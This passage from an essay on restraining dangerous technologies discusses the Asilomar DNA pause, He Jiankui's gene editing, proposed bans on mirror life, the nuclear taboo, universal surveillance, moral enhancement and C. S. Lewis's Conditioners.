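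The objection is strongest when others can undo a mistake, as when critics can refute an unpopular theory after publication. It is weaker for irreversible mistakes, such as Austin's release of rabbits.

### What researchers agree not to do

Biologists managed to act as a group in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, whose laboratory had planned such an experiment, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest work. As far as anyone knows, they all did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued its own version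 for the research it funded.

Conditions favoured the Asilomar pause on recombinant DNA experiments because few laboratories could do them, many depended on public grants, and the pause lasted only about seven months. The scientists were also agreeing only to postpone the work. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was expanding a secret weapons programme that later used the new methods. The accidents that people feared did not happen, and officials later relaxed most of the rules. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause research together, but not that their pause prevented a disaster.

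He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke a similar norm. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create children from gene-edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent him from passing it on, so the editing exposed the girls to risk for little benefit. A third edited child was born the following year. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and found that he had forged ethical review documents.

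Several American scientists had known about He's plans. Some advised against them, but none raised a public alarm. The norm kept most scientists from joining in, but it was not strong enough to make those who knew report a colleague. Sandberg observes that large groups always contain some outliers, and by 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR.

China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos, and no one has publicly confirmed another birth, although American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025. The norm has had only one known violator, which is a fairly good record if the harm is limited to three children, but it would have failed completely if that person had made something that spread.

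### The call not to create mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of its key sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so they might not detect it, and the organisms that normally eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

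In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms, and released a 299-page technical report with the warning. They estimated that the ability to create one was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria were giving up their own ambitions. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass say they began working on a mirror cell around 2018. They now think research towards mirror life should stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. They call themselves passionate defenders of scientific freedom and say they seldom support bans.

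The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that other researchers consider the alarm premature because nobody has shown that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat from it. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* adds that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report, and that nobody knows how infectious or deadly a mirror organism would be.

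*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason not to wait for proof that mirror life is dangerous. It argues that there would be few reliable warning signs, and that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. Scientists can test how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces, but they could not settle the question directly without creating the organism they fear.

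A ban on mirror organisms would sacrifice relatively little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts warned about them and gave their owners a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria do not exist and seem to have few benefits. Individual mirror molecules are more useful, since drugs made from them could last longer in the body. The UK government's *Mirror life* reports that experts at a British roundtable in January 2025 therefore wanted a clear distinction between such molecules and anything that can replicate itself.

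It is harder to agree on where research should stop. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, which are mirror versions of the structures that build a cell's proteins.

By 2026 the norm had some official support. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work may lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. But the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop such work by all American organisations, including privately funded ones. In September the Chinese site Huxiu reported that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*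 reports that several American funders have said they won't pay for research aimed at creating it.

These measures may have to restrain a growing number of people. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned, as quoted by BBC Science Focus, that further progress could reduce the cost of creating mirror life and so increase the range of people who might try. If ten laboratories could create mirror life and each had a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be just under 10%. With 50 laboratories, it would be about 40%.

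Kalra and colleagues want the United States to cooperate with other scientific powers, especially China, and to commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. This advice makes sense if a mirror organism would endanger its makers as much as anyone else, because then, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a rival's attempt would be no reason to build one too. The danger is that some government will think it can control the organism and use it as a weapon.

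The American policy covers much more than mirror life, and some of its other restrictions could do harm. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the wording is so unclear that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly, according to Huxiu. The 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, remain on hold. Tuberculosis is an odd disease to single out in a policy meant to prevent catastrophe, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

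### How strong is the nuclear taboo?

Voters and leaders can also come to regard a weapon as wrong to use. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Nina Tannenwald (2007) argues that this helps to explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation is only part of the explanation, because the United States also held back in its wars against North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq, none of which had nuclear weapons. Tannenwald found evidence in official records that American leaders felt constrained by opinion at home and abroad, and eventually by their own sense of what a civilised country does. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that they felt its influence.

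American leaders also had practical reasons to hold back. Vietnam's jungles offered few suitable targets, and the Soviet Union might have responded or given its allies more help. Historical records rarely show which reason was decisive, so other political scientists have tried to measure the taboo with experiments.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a fictional news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about the same number of civilians. When both attacks were equally likely to succeed, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear attack had a 90% chance of success and the conventional attack had only 45%, about half preferred the nuclear one.

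Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested a harder choice. In their story, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and the United States invades. The invasion stalls, and the president can either continue to Tehran, at an expected cost of 20,000 American soldiers' lives, or bomb Iran's second-largest city to force a surrender. Different groups read different versions:

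| Alternative to continuing the invasion | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear attack that kills 100,000 civilians | About 56% |
| Nuclear attack that kills 2 million civilians | About 48% |
| Conventional bombing that kills 100,000 civilians | About 67% |

Comparing the two attacks that kill 100,000 people isolates the aversion to nuclear weapons, which reduced support by about 11 percentage points. The aversion is real but much weaker than a taboo ought to be. Increasing the deaths twentyfold reduced support by only about another eight points.

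These results weaken the idea that the public would stop a president who wanted to use the bomb. Americans may have kept the taboo for so long partly because they have seldom faced a war in which breaking it seemed likely to save thousands of their own soldiers. The results do not refute Tannenwald, because her argument is largely about leaders, and because people answered within minutes, without hearing from generals, allies or opponents of the attack.

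Sandberg thinks a strong taboo also limits the spread of biological weapons, which are banned by a treaty that has no means of enforcement. But public disapproval does not reliably match the actual danger. He notes that EU restrictions have strongly limited genetically modified crops, although scientific reviews have found no evidence that the approved ones are more dangerous to eat than ordinary crops. A government that encourages public fear of a technology may find it hard to confine that fear to the dangerous uses.

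### Watching everyone

Norms do little to restrain someone who wants to do harm. Bostrom imagines a system of preventive policing designed to stop such people. Everyone would wear a recording device, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag", and software would monitor the recordings. He calculates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of its economic output.

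Every country has unsolved murders, so ordinary policing would miss too many people if anyone could build one of Nick Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes". A society that waited for such a discovery before building a more effective system of policing might not finish it in time.

Even if officials were honest, the software's errors would be a serious problem. Suppose 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning an attack, and the software detects 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 of the attackers and miss ten, but it would also flag about eight million innocent people. Officers would have to investigate roughly 8,000 innocent people for each attacker they found.

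Dishonest officials are the greater worry. Even in a democracy with courts and a free press, the FBI secretly recorded Martin Luther King in hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. Human Rights Watch (2019), in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, analysed an app that police used in Xinjiang, where the government has detained very large numbers of Muslims. The app marked various behaviours as suspicious, including using too much electricity and not socialising with neighbours. A worldwide system would give some officials far greater powers, and the people best placed to expose abuse would be wearing the devices too.

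Better design might make surveillance less dangerous. Nielsen mentions "provably beneficial surveillance" as a possibility but calls it speculative for now. For example, a sensor might report the presence of a forbidden material and record nothing else. But whoever controls the list of forbidden things could add others to it, such as a banned book.

Governments can also watch materials instead of people. Shops in the European Union must report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals that can be made into explosives, and companies that make DNA can screen their customers' orders. This works as long as the weapon requires something unusual. Universal surveillance would be necessary only for a weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials, such as the glass and metal in Bostrom's example. Nobody knows of such a weapon that could destroy a city, whereas surveillance has already been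 abused. Until someone discovers one, the case for watching materials is much stronger than the case for watching everyone.

### Making people better

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want to change people's motives. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they start from the premise that it is easier to do harm than good. Almost any driver could kill several people on the way to work, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Technology increases the harm one person can do, while human morality evolved in small groups. People care most about those close to them, discount the distant future and feel little more for a million victims than for a handful. Voters in democracies share these weaknesses, so Persson and Savulescu doubt that they will accept the sacrifices needed to address problems such as climate change.

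They accept that education and argument can improve people's behaviour, but think these have worked too slowly to keep pace with technology. They therefore want research into drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical methods that might strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

The scientific basis for this is weak. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo before a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger. Of the men who took oxytocin, 45% handed over the maximum, compared with 21% of those who took the placebo. But a much larger study in 2020 found no general effect on trust. Other experiments suggested that oxytocin makes people favour their own group, which could make conflicts between groups worse. Even a drug that reliably increased generosity in a laboratory game might not affect how someone votes on a carbon tax.

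The bioethicist John Harris objects that moral enhancement threatens freedom. He argues that doing good has value partly because people could have done wrong, and that someone whose brain rules out wrongdoing makes no moral choice. Persson and Savulescu answer that kind people are no less free than cruel ones, so a treatment that made people kinder need not reduce their freedom. This answer is convincing if the treatment only strengthens one motive among many, but less convincing for the "God Machine", their thought experiment about a machine that alters people's intentions whenever they are about to do something terribly wrong. Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine would take away some freedom, but think that preventing murder could justify the loss.

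The people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to ask for it, so in 2008 Persson and Savulescu suggested that a safe treatment should probably be compulsory. Some authority would then have to decide which motives to strengthen, and by Persson and Savulescu's own account, its members would share the failings that made the treatment necessary. A government could easily decide that obedience was a virtue and use the treatment to make people more obedient.

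A treatment would also have to work on almost everyone to prevent the worst attacks. If one person in a million would destroy civilisation given the chance, there are 8,000 such people, and a treatment that reformed 99% of them would leave 80. It would be more useful against dangers such as pollution, where nearly everybody contributes a little and a modest change in the average person would help. Altruism would not remove the unilateralist's curse either, because everyone in Bostrom and colleagues' model already acts for the common good. People who cared more about the world might even be quicker to act alone.

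### Lewis and the Conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really power that some people exercise over others, with nature as the instrument. His examples included aeroplanes, which let a government bomb people who have none, and contraception, which lets one generation decide which members of the next will exist.

Lewis then imagined a generation that could use psychology and selective breeding to give its descendants whatever character it liked. It would be more powerful than any generation after it, because it would have shaped them all. A small group within that generation, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would choose what its descendants would be like.

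The Conditioners would have to decide what values to instil. Lewis thought they could not appeal to ordinary morality, because they would regard it as one more thing to manufacture. That would leave only their own impulses, which came from heredity, digestion and chance. He concluded that humanity's final victory over nature would put humanity back under nature's control.

This last step is doubtful, because people who study where moral beliefs come from usually keep their own, and Conditioners might sincerely try to pass on kindness or honesty. But the argument about power does not depend on this step, since even kind Conditioners would leave their descendants with no say in what they became.

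One reply is that most steering does not affect anyone's character. A carbon tax changes prices, and a vaccine changes how the body responds to a virus. Where steering does affect what people value, it can rely on informed consent and shared institutions. An adult who knows what a drug does and can stop taking it has a choice that Lewis's descendants lack. Austrians voted on Zwentendorf themselves, and later voters could have reversed the decision. Lewis did not object to moral teaching. He compared good teachers to adult birds that teach their young to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

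However, people not yet born cannot consent, and nobody can consent on behalf of strangers who might die because someone else refused a treatment. Shared institutions can partly make up for this by keeping decisions open to revision. A generation has much less power over the next when it writes a school curriculum, which the next can rewrite, than when it makes a permanent genetic change. Even if nobody guided technology, other people's choices would still affect future generations. Companies that sell advertising already influence what children want without the children's agreement.
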